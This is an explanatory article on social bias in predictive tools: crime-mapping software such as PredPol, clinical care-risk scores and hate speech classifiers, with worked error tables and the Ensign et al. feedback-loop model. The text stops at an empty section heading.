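# Social bias in crime prediction, clinical risk tools and hate speech detection

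## What these systems predict and what "bias" means

Police forces, hospitals and online platforms use software to predict things they cannot see directly, such as where the next burglary will happen, which patients are about to become seriously ill, or whether a post attacks people for their religion. The software finds patterns in old records and applies them to new cases. Those records come from patrol officers, doctors, billing departments and people paid to read posts, who have not always treated every social group alike. Researchers call the consequences algorithmic bias, but the term covers several different problems, and people who use it often mean different things by it.

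### Three tools

Los Angeles police tried out a crime map between November 2011 and January 2013, in a trial that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) report in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. At 4 a.m. each day a program scored every 150-metre-square box in a police division, using the previous 365 days of crime reports. The trial measured burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations. The score was the expected rate of crime in box n at time t:

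λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μₙ is the box's long-run crime rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the same box, at times tᵢ. Each earlier crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and the extra risk fades at rate ω. Seismologists use the same kind of model for aftershocks. At roll call, officers picked up a printed map of the twenty boxes with the highest predicted rates and were told to spend any spare time inside them. The program used only the date, time, type and address of past crimes, so race was not an input. Its boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as boxes that police analysts picked.

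The second tool is a score used to pick patients for extra care. Many US health systems offer additional help, such as a dedicated nurse, to people with complicated needs, but there are fewer places than patients, so software ranks them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that one widely used tool predicted what a patient's care would cost and used that prediction to measure how sick the patient would be, which produced a significant racial bias. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), which recounts the finding, this kind of scoring is applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

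To detect hate speech, a platform might pay annotators to read a large sample of posts and mark each one as hateful or not. Developers train a model on the marked posts, and the model gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. The platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human moderator.

### The steps they share

The *target* is what the user of a system wants to know. Developers rarely have the target in their data, so they choose a *label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. *Inputs* are the information the model uses to make its prediction. In *training*, a program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels of past cases as closely as possible. The finished model gives each new case a *score*, and someone acts on the cases above a *threshold*.

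| | Crime map | Care score | Post classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Where crime will occur | How ill a patient will be | Whether a post is hateful |
| Label | Crimes in police records | Medical costs | Annotators' marks |
| Inputs | Time, place and type of past crimes | Past diagnoses, treatments and bills | The words of the post |
| Score | Expected crime rate in a box | Predicted cost | Number from 0 to 1 |
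| Threshold | Top 20 boxes per shift | Highest-ranked patients | Cut-off set by the platform |
| Action | Officers patrol the box | Staff offer a place | Removal, or review by a moderator |

Training uses the label, not the target. If the two differ for one social group, training the model better will only bring its predictions closer to the label.

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies seven places in this sequence where harm can start, some of them before anyone writes code. For example, a reoffending score for arrested people applies only to those whom officers decided to arrest. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model can satisfy a fairness test within that population even though the test does not account for how people came to be in it.

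A different problem arises when the chosen label measures the outcome differently across groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that measures quality at several factories by counting workers' errors. If inspectors watch one factory more closely, they will find more errors there, and management may respond by watching it even more closely. Similarly, medical records use a diagnosis as a proxy for having a condition, but doctors miss or misdiagnose some conditions more often in some groups than in others.

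Even when the label is sound, a group can be too small in the data for a model to learn much about it. Pregnant people, for example, might make up 5% of even a carefully drawn medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40. Labels can also be missing for a whole class of people. Defendants jailed before trial have no chance of re-arrest, so developers usually leave them out of the training data. The same input can also mean different things depending on who produced it. Researchers studying tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them, and learned that some apparently aggressive lines were lyrics by a local rapper, which a general-purpose language tool could not recognize.

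Training usually minimises average error over all cases, so the largest group has the most influence, and a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on other groups. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms, and people can reasonably disagree about where to set it. Suresh and Guttag note that in policing, officers may want to miss no one dangerous, while residents may worry more about the system flagging harmless people. Users may also act on a score in ways the developers did not intend. For example, some courts have used scores for the risk of future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be.

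The right repair depends on which step caused the bias. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker has a hiring model that rates women poorly, so he also adds data on women and retrains, but nothing changes. His labels are human assessors' ratings of candidates, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

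### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital tests a care score on last year's patients, with 1,000 in each of two groups. The score is meant to predict whether a patient will have a medical emergency within the year. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High score, emergency recorded | 240 | 120 |
| High score, no emergency recorded | 160 | 80 |
| Low score, emergency recorded | 60 | 80 |
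| Low score, no emergency recorded | 540 | 720 |
| Base rate | 300 of 1,000 = 30% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700 = 23% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 300 = 20% | 80 of 200 = 40% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group with a record of the predicted event. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the event that the system wrongly flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of cases with the event that it misses. *Calibration* means that cases with the same score have the event at the same rate in every group. This score is calibrated because 60% of high scorers had an emergency in both Group A (240 of 400) and Group B (120 of 200), as did 10% of low scorers in each group. But it misses emergencies twice as often in Group B as in Group A. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot be calibrated and also have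 equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on how the prediction is used. When a clinical risk tool decides who gets a nurse, the false negative is the serious error, because a false positive only gives a nurse to someone who did not need one. When a hate speech classifier produces a false positive, it silences a person who did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score that predicts reoffending. Disproportionately many false positives among Black prisoners seem unfair to them if the flag keeps people in prison, but not if it gets them helpful services.

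Every rate in the table compares the score with the *recorded* event. Suppose another 100 low-scoring patients in Group B had emergencies that no hospital recorded, because the patients never reached one. Group B's true base rate is then 30%, the same as Group A's, and the score missed 180 of the group's 300 emergencies, or 60%. The score is also no longer calibrated across the groups, since 22.5% of Group B's low scorers had an emergency, compared with 10% of Group A's. Nobody at the hospital could discover any of this from its own figures.

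### Four things people call bias

*Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines the term as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes, and adds that people also use it as shorthand for problems at every stage of building and using AI. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), which sorts biases by where they arise, uses the term much more narrowly, only for bias that the algorithm adds and that was not already in the data. A crime map that faithfully reproduced skewed police records would clearly count as algorithmic bias under Birhane's definition but not under the survey's.

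People who call a system biased can mean different things. To a statistician, bias is a systematic error, an estimate that is off in a consistent direction. A crime forecast that was 10% too high in every box would be biased in this sense, but the top twenty boxes would be the same and no neighbourhood would be worse off than another. Other people mean that errors fall unequally across groups, like the 20% and 40% false negative rates above. Bias can also mean unequal outcomes, such as 400 people in Group A getting a nurse and only 200 in Group B. Whether that is objectionable depends on how many people in each group needed one, which the hospital's records may not show accurately.

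Unlawful discrimination is defined by statutes and courts, and it differs from the other three. Mitchell and colleagues observe that different outcomes by race are often a concern even where they break no particular law. A decision can also be illegal even though it rests on an accurate prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most contexts the law forbids decision-makers to use race or sex as a stand-in for a legitimate quantity, such as the chance of repaying a loan, even though these traits often help to predict such things.

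### Accurate and still unjust

Mitchell and colleagues argue that even perfectly measured crime data, though statistically unbiased, would be biased in a moral sense, because crime rates reflect the society that produced them, including its decisions about what to define as a crime. A burglary map built on such data would have no systematic error and would not miss one group's burglaries more often than another's. But suppose that burglary is more common in one poor, mostly Black district, and that the district is poor partly because of decades of housing discrimination. Police using the map would send more patrols there, and residents would face more stops.

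The philosopher Deborah Hellman (2023) calls this compounding injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, she distinguishes it from the more familiar situation in which past injustice has made the data inaccurate. Better data will help in that situation, but not with compounding injustice, because the data already accurately record a real disadvantage.

One objection is that ignoring an accurate forecast would leave the district's residents less protected from burglary. Hellman's view can accommodate this because, on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, compounding an earlier injustice is a moral reason against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Whether they do depends largely on what the police or the city can do with the forecast. Using the same map to decide where to improve locks and street lighting would burden residents much less than extra stops. Mathematical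 fairness measures don't help with this choice. They can show that a decision falls evenly across groups, but Mitchell and colleagues stress that they don't show whether any of the available actions is acceptable.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this language goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report, summarises the scheme. A computer system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. A systematic error without an unfair outcome is not bias, and neither is a one-off unfairness. The uniformly high crime forecast would therefore not count as biased.

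Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias by origin. *Pre-existing* bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that usually existed before the system. Arrest records from a heavily patrolled district would carry it into a crime model. *Technical* bias comes from the design, including attempts to force human matters into a form a computer can handle. The workshop report's example is a voting machine whose long written instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. A modern example might be a form that requires annotators to mark a post as hateful or not, with no option to say that it depends on who wrote it. *Emergent* bias appears only in use, often after the designers have finished, when the users or their values change. A classifier trained before a community reclaimed a slur would start to flag that community's ordinary conversation.

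Later schemes have more categories but keep the same basic outline. Suresh and Guttag match pre-existing bias to what they call historical bias, and Mehrabi and colleagues keep the name emergent bias. Birhane reports the argument that the term "algorithmic bias" is itself too abstract, because it makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental side effect for which nobody is responsible.

### Why these three belong together

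Crime maps, care scores and post classifiers all learn from labelled records, unlike the machines in the 1996 workshop report. A burglary enters the police record when a victim calls or an officer finds it, and someone writes it down. A medical bill exists because a patient reached a doctor and someone was prepared to pay. A post counts as hateful in the training data because an annotator judged it hateful. Each label records how a person or institution responded to a crime, an illness or a post, and that response may differ by group even when the crime, illness or post was the same.

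Some prediction tools avoid this problem because the outcome they predict can be observed directly. For example, some US courts use software to predict whether a defendant will attend a hearing, and the clerk can see and record who attends, whereas there is no comparable record of unreported burglaries or untreated illness.

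## Crime records as a measure of where police look

Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) note in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* that the chance that a crime enters police records can vary from place to place, as can the way officials classify it. A map of recorded crime therefore partly reflects who calls the police and where officers spend their time.

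Crime records contain *reported incidents*, which a victim or witness told the police about, and *discovered incidents*, which an officer was present to observe. Burglaries are mostly reported, since the victim usually finds out after the thief has gone. Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so records of it consist largely of what officers found. Many crimes are neither reported nor discovered. According to US government figures for 2018, cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), victims or others reported 63% of robberies to the police, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

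### Equal crime, unequal records

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same population and the same amount of crime. Residents of North report most burglaries, while residents of South often don't. Patrols spend much more time in South.

| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burglaries committed | 500 | 500 |
| Share that residents report | 60% | 30% |
| Burglaries on record | 300 | 150 |
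| Drug offences committed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that patrols discover | 1% | 10% |
| Drug offences on record | 20 | 200 |
| All offences on record | 320 | 350 |

A program trained on the burglary records would rate North twice as risky as South, while one trained on the drug records would rate South ten times as risky as North. The totals look about right only because two large errors cancel out.

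The number of recorded crimes is R = N × q, where N is the true number of crimes and q is the share that reaches the records. A program that has only R cannot work out N or q. South's 150 recorded burglaries could equally be 250 burglaries with 60% reported. A change in R over time could likewise come from a change in either N or q. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime policy in Bolivia, and in its model the chance that a victim reports a crime depends partly on trust in institutions. A reform that increases trust in the police can therefore raise recorded crime even if the number of victims does not rise.

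### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known test of a crime map trained on discovered incidents is *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a San Francisco nonprofit. They used an algorithm published by the founders of PredPol, then one of the largest US vendors of crime prediction software. The algorithm belongs to the same family of aftershock models as the Los Angeles crime map.

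To find out whether police records were skewed, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police. They built a synthetic population of imaginary residents whose age, sex, race, income and home location matched census data for Oakland. As Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice*, they then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate the probability that a person with each profile had used illegal drugs in the past year. They used that probability to randomly assign each imaginary resident as a user or non-user.

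The resulting map showed drug use spread across the whole city, with more users only where more people lived. The police map for 2010 instead showed drug arrests concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011, then counted how often it marked each square of the city as a hot spot. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in every group, and slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15%. Low-income households would also have received a disproportionate share of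 the patrols.

Those results assume that extra patrols find no extra crime. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included these additional crimes in the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the places it was already targeting. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's predictions shape the data it is next trained on. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase, so the run shows what would happen if patrols found more crime but isn't evidence that they do.

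The main comparison depends on the accuracy of the health survey estimate. It assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rates as similar people nationwide, and that they tell interviewers the truth. It also places drug users at home, although the police may catch them elsewhere. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents in the data involved possession. About a third involved selling or distributing drugs, and a survey of users is a poor guide to where dealers sell. The 200-fold gap in arrests therefore probably overstates the gap in enforcement, though dealing is unlikely to explain the whole gap in arrests.

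### PredPol's two replies

PredPol used only the type, place and time of past crimes, so its founders called it race-neutral. The Oakland test also used only those inputs and still produced a two-to-one racial disparity. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, location provides much of the same information as race.

In the company's second and better reply, its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said that PredPol did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. It used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, which adds that Oakland was not a customer. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, similarly predicted only serious violent crime, on the grounds that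 reports of it depend less on whether police are around.

Lum answered that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check the police records against an independent survey, and that the same problem would arise with any records that miss more crime in some places than in others. She added that any reasonable model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland data. Her general point is sound, but the Oakland data can't show how large the problem is for burglary or robbery. Victims' reasons for calling the police differ from officers' reasons for searching someone, so the resulting errors could be small, or could favour different neighbourhoods.

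### When victims supply the data

Akpinar and colleagues tested the kind of data that PredPol said it used. Few cities know how many of their crimes go unreported, but Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it to the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

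The researchers simulated six years of crimes with an aftershock model, then randomly deleted some until each district's crime rate matched its rate of victims in the survey. They treated the remaining crimes as the true ones. They then deleted more, leaving each district only the share that its victims would have reported, and trained a PredPol-style model on about four years of the reported crimes. For each of the next 189 days, the model picked 50 hot spots from a grid of squares one kilometre wide. They ran the simulation 50 times.

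Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in Bogotá, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%, so for every 1,000 residents it had 180 victims and about 23 reports. Kennedy had a lower rate of victims, 13%, but a reporting rate of 28%, which meant 130 victims and about 36 reports per 1,000 residents. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126.1%. A model trained on all crimes, including unreported ones, gave each district about the right number, so the missing reports caused the errors. The data contained no arrests, and the simulation had no patrols that could influence later events.

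Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in many districts closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district, because dividing by one rate raises every square by the same factor, regardless of how many reports are missing from each. A full correction would need reporting rates for hundreds of tiny areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) later proposed a method for fitting this type of crime model when some of the crimes are missing, and demonstrated it on a similar simulation of Bogotá.

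Low reporting does not always go with poverty. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had a below-average reporting rate, but so did the very poor district of Ciudad Bolívar, at 17%. Reporting does not follow a simple pattern by race either. Akpinar and colleagues cite a US study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. They also cite research from Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Researchers therefore have to study each city separately to find out which neighbourhoods police would over-police and which they would neglect if they followed a predictive map.

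Most cities have no survey as detailed as Bogotá's. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues tried to find suspicious gaps in Mexico City's crime records using the records alone. They divided more than 1.8 million records among 1,058 hexagonal areas, used a model to match each area with others whose records followed similar patterns, and measured how far its records differed from theirs, for example in the timing of reports. Officials can use large differences to decide where to investigate, but the researchers say that independent evidence, such as victim surveys, would be needed to determine whether an area has little crime or few people who report it.

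Police records of violence are easier to check than those of burglary, which leaves no hospital record to compare them with. Injured people may go to hospital without calling the police, so hospital data can include violence that police records miss. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, note that analysts can locate lasting hot spots of violence by combining police, hospital and ambulance data.

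### Records from unlawful policing

Police can also distort the records of reported incidents. Akpinar and colleagues cite Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) for documented cases of officers discouraging victims from filing complaints to keep serious crime figures down. That paper, *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, uses "dirty policing" for flawed, racially biased and sometimes unlawful practices, and "dirty data" for the records they produce. Richardson and colleagues examined 13 US jurisdictions, with case studies of Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County in Arizona, where extensive evidence of corrupt or unlawful policing coincided with the use of prediction software or a strong interest in it. They argue that software trained on such records can't avoid the influence of the policing that produced them, and that vendors have not given sufficient assurances that they remove or correct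 the affected data.

The case studies show that tainted records existed in places that were using or considering prediction software. That is a good reason to worry, but outsiders rarely knew which records went into a given system. In Maricopa County, for example, the police in Mesa used PredPol, and Akpinar and colleagues consider it difficult to draw definitive conclusions about the effect. Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues therefore go too far in *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness* when they read the case studies as strong evidence that the software makes corrupt departments worse.

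### PredPol's real predictions

In 2021 Gizmodo and The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, published an analysis of PredPol's predictions. Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021) describes how links on a Los Angeles police web page led to cloud storage that the company had left open. The journalists downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They kept only predictions for the 38 US police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of data, which left 5.9 million from 2018 to 2021. More than one in 33 US residents were potentially subject to patrols based on these predictions, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

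Each prediction was a box 500 feet wide. The journalists matched the boxes to census block groups, which average about 1,600 people. They then compared the 5% of block groups with the most predictions to the jurisdiction as a whole. The Black share of the population was higher in these block groups in 66% of jurisdictions, the Latino share in 55%, and the white share in only 21%. Low-income households were over-represented in 71% of jurisdictions. Because block groups are much bigger than the boxes, the journalists also examined individual blocks in 135 areas whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two thirds of these areas, the most-targeted block had a larger Black or Latino share than the area's median block.

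MacDonald told The Markup that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there reported more crime. He may be right about many of these areas. The journalists had no independent measure of crime and could not check whether the predicted crimes took place, so they could not tell whether a neighbourhood had more crime or only more reports. But a higher number of reports doesn't establish that patrols were going to the right places. Kennedy had more reports per resident than Usaquén, but fewer victims per resident.

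The leak did undermine the company's earlier reply about drugs, because some departments were using PredPol to predict drug crime. One was Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 such predictions. MacDonald said that the company advised against this but that police departments made their own decisions.

The effect on residents is much less certain. Nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded to the predictions. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, show that officers responded to less than 2% of them. In the ten departments with usable data, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the overall pattern, in some cases because the predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks in affluent white areas. PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, has since shut down, according to The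 Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

We also have to compare any disparity in the software's predictions with what the police would do without it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot spot policing, which sends officers where past crimes are densest. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of eight set-ups. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. However, its bias grew faster, so this advantage might not last. In some set-ups the excess police went to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

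The simulation by Semsar and colleagues is useful evidence that old-fashioned crime maps share the problem, but it leaves out the differences in reporting between neighbourhoods that Bogotá illustrates. It treats police records as the full set of crimes and assumes that residents report 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood.

### Lists of people

Some systems score individuals. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander unexpectedly visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which Lum and Isaac write came from an analysis of location and arrest data. The city's Strategic Subject List used an algorithm to identify people at risk of committing gun violence or becoming victims of it. In 2017 the Chicago Sun-Times obtained the database and reported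 that 85% of the highest-scoring people were Black men, some with no violent record.

Arrests depend partly on where police look, whether they are used to measure crime in a place or by a person. Suppose two men use cannabis equally often, but only one lives where officers regularly stop and search people. By the age of 25, he might have three arrests and the other man none, and a model that counts arrests will rate him as the greater risk. Jorgensen and colleagues cite research showing that how likely police are to learn of a crime varies significantly with race, sex and age, and that tools for predicting reoffending can make racial bias worse as a result.

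The 85% figure alone does not prove that the scores were wrong. The list was also meant to find likely victims, so testing the scores would require comparing it with the people who were later shot. But mistakes on such a list affect named individuals. In 2020, the Tampa Bay Times found that sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, had made more than 12,500 checks on people whom the office's tools had forecast to commit crimes. At least one in ten people on the sheriff's list were minors, many with only one or two arrests.

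People who know policing well seem to regard risk profiling of individuals as a more serious danger than hot spot mapping. Jorgensen and colleagues asked mixed groups of British police officers (15 in total), community representatives (11) and academics (four), most of them recruited through a national programme on race and policing, to rate 13 uses of AI. All three groups that rated hot spot mapping considered it a medium risk, acceptable in specific contexts with rigorous checks. All four that rated risk profiling of individuals said that the police should not use it. They objected to predicting what a person will do at all, so better data would not have changed their minds.

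## How predictions reshape the data they learn from

Lum and Isaac produced a feedback loop in one simulation of one city. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) worked out mathematically when such a loop should occur and how large the error becomes. A loop is *runaway* if police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

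### One officer, two areas

Ensign and colleagues imagine a police district with two areas, A and B, and a single officer who can visit only one of them each day. An urn of coloured balls stands for the crime records. Each red ball is a recorded crime in A, and each black ball is a recorded crime in B. A day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball means a visit to A, and a black ball means a visit to B.
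2. During the visit, the officer sees a crime with probability λ_A in A or λ_B in B.
3. If the officer sees a crime, another ball of that area's colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays the same.

The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and its chance of a visit. Ideally, an area with 40% of the crime would get 40% of the visits. The set-up favours the software by assuming that the officer is unprejudiced and discovers crime at its true rate in both areas. The only flaw is that nobody records the crimes in the area the officer does not visit.

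Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but the urn starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones because police used to spend most of their time in A. The officer now goes to A on about 80% of days, so about 80% of the new balls are red, and the share of red balls stays near 80% instead of moving towards the correct 50%. Chance shifts the share a little, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, so the share eventually settles.

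The urn's share of red balls settles at a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The average of this distribution is n_A/(n_A + n_B). An urn that starts with 80 red and 20 black balls will almost always end up between 70% and 90% red. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The formula does not include the true crime rate. An officer who chose where to patrol by tossing a fair coin every morning would do better, because the records would gradually show that the areas had equal crime rates.

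### Crime rates of 10% and 11%

Now suppose that the officer sees a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A should get 47.6% of the visits. If the share of red balls is x, the probability that the next new ball is red is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

The chance that the next new ball is red is always lower than x, the current share of red balls, as long as the urn contains both colours. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the share of red balls tends to fall. When it reaches 47.6%, the correct figure, the next new ball has a 45.2% chance of being red, so the share keeps falling. B's slightly higher crime rate counts twice, because B gets more visits and each visit finds more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

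The proof describes only the long run, and a one-point difference in crime could take a very long time to empty a neighbourhood of police. If each area starts with 100 balls, the average drift in this formula would bring A's share down to a third only after roughly 300,000 more recorded crimes. With software that uses only recent records, as the Los Angeles crime map did, the share would drift faster because old records would no longer slow the change.

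### Adding reports from residents

Most crime software also uses reported incidents, which reach the police from both areas every day, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, which add up to 1. The officer discovers crimes at rates d_A and d_B, and residents report them at rates r_A and r_B. When the share of red balls is x, the urn gains on an average day

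red: x·w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A

black: (1 − x)·w_d·d_B + w_r·r_B

The share stops changing when red balls make up the same proportion of the new balls as of the old ones. This condition gives a quadratic equation. If B is the area with more crime, the solution is

x* = (1+κ)/2 − √(((1+κ)/2)² − λ*κ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x* is the share of visits that A gets in the long run.
- λ* = r_A/(r_A + r_B) is A's share of all reports. The model assumes that reports match true crime, so this is also A's share of crime.
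- R = w_r(r_A + r_B) is the total weight of the reports.
- Δ_d = w_d(d_B − d_A) is the weighted difference between the two discovery rates.
- κ = R/Δ_d compares the two. It is large when reports dominate the data or when the areas have similar crime rates.

Take crime rates of 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B, with both kinds of incident weighted equally. Then R = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Δ_d = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so κ = 5. A's share of crime is λ* = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The formula gives x* = 3 − √(9 − 2) = 0.354, so A gets 35.4% of the patrols although it has 40% of the crime. Other weights give very different errors:

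| Weight of discovered incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 40.0% (correct) |
| 10% | 39.5% |
| 50% | 35.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% |
| 100% | 0% |

With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights for reported and discovered incidents, area A would get 46.4% of patrols instead of 47.6%. With discovered incidents alone, it would eventually get none. PredPol's defence that it relied on crimes reported by victims therefore partly answers the concern about a feedback loop, although such reports cause other errors. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains unless discovered incidents get very little weight or the areas have almost the same crime rate. Police have little use for a forecast if all their areas are about equally risky.

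### Discarding records from heavily patrolled areas

If the officer visits A on 90% of days and B on the rest, the officer will discover nine times as many incidents in A even when the areas have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding each incident with a probability equal to its area's share of the visits. If the crime rate is 10% in both areas, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B over 1,000 days. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves about nine from each. If A's crime rate were 20%, the officer would find about 180 crimes there and 18 would remain after the correction, correctly showing twice as much crime in A as in B.

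Survey researchers make a similar correction when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be interviewed. The filter keeps reported incidents because they do not depend on where the officer goes. A police force could use it without seeing the vendor's code, since it changes only the records that go into the software.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, treating the estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. They paired the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) first with the area that had the second most (379), then with a randomly chosen area (7). Estimated drug use was far more even, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day respectively. The top area should therefore have received 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second.

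Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols 1,000 times. When the model used only discovered incidents and no filter, the top area ended up with all the patrols in both pairings. Adding reported incidents at equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it. With the filter, the split settled near the correct figures, whether or not reported incidents were included. The researchers then simulated a year of PredPol's published algorithm 300 times, training it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, the results varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct split.

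The filter relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at rates that match true crime. It corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers search more people in B and so find an offence on 20% of visits, compared with 10% in A. The filtered records would show twice as much crime in B, and B would get two thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the filter might fail if discovery and reporting rates don't match true crime, and that considerable evidence suggests they don't. In the Bogotá survey, for example, victims in some districts were more than twice as likely to report a crime as victims in others.

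Prejudice can also make an area's recorded risk too low or too high. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, Brantingham considers an officer who is biased against a social group. If a member of that group is burgled, the officer may record the crime as trespassing or discourage the victim from filing a report, which lowers the recorded risk and can lead to too few patrols. If a member of that group is a suspect, the officer may upgrade trespassing to burglary, which raises the recorded risk and can lead to too many patrols.

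Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, also tested how distorted data would affect the algorithm. He removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes from simulated data, or added the same percentages. According to Semsar and colleagues, only substantial removals changed the model's estimates by more than one standard deviation, while additions did so from about 10%. This is somewhat reassuring about small recording errors, but the test did not cover what happens when predictions based on slightly wrong records determine where police collect new records.

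### A simulated city with 25 areas

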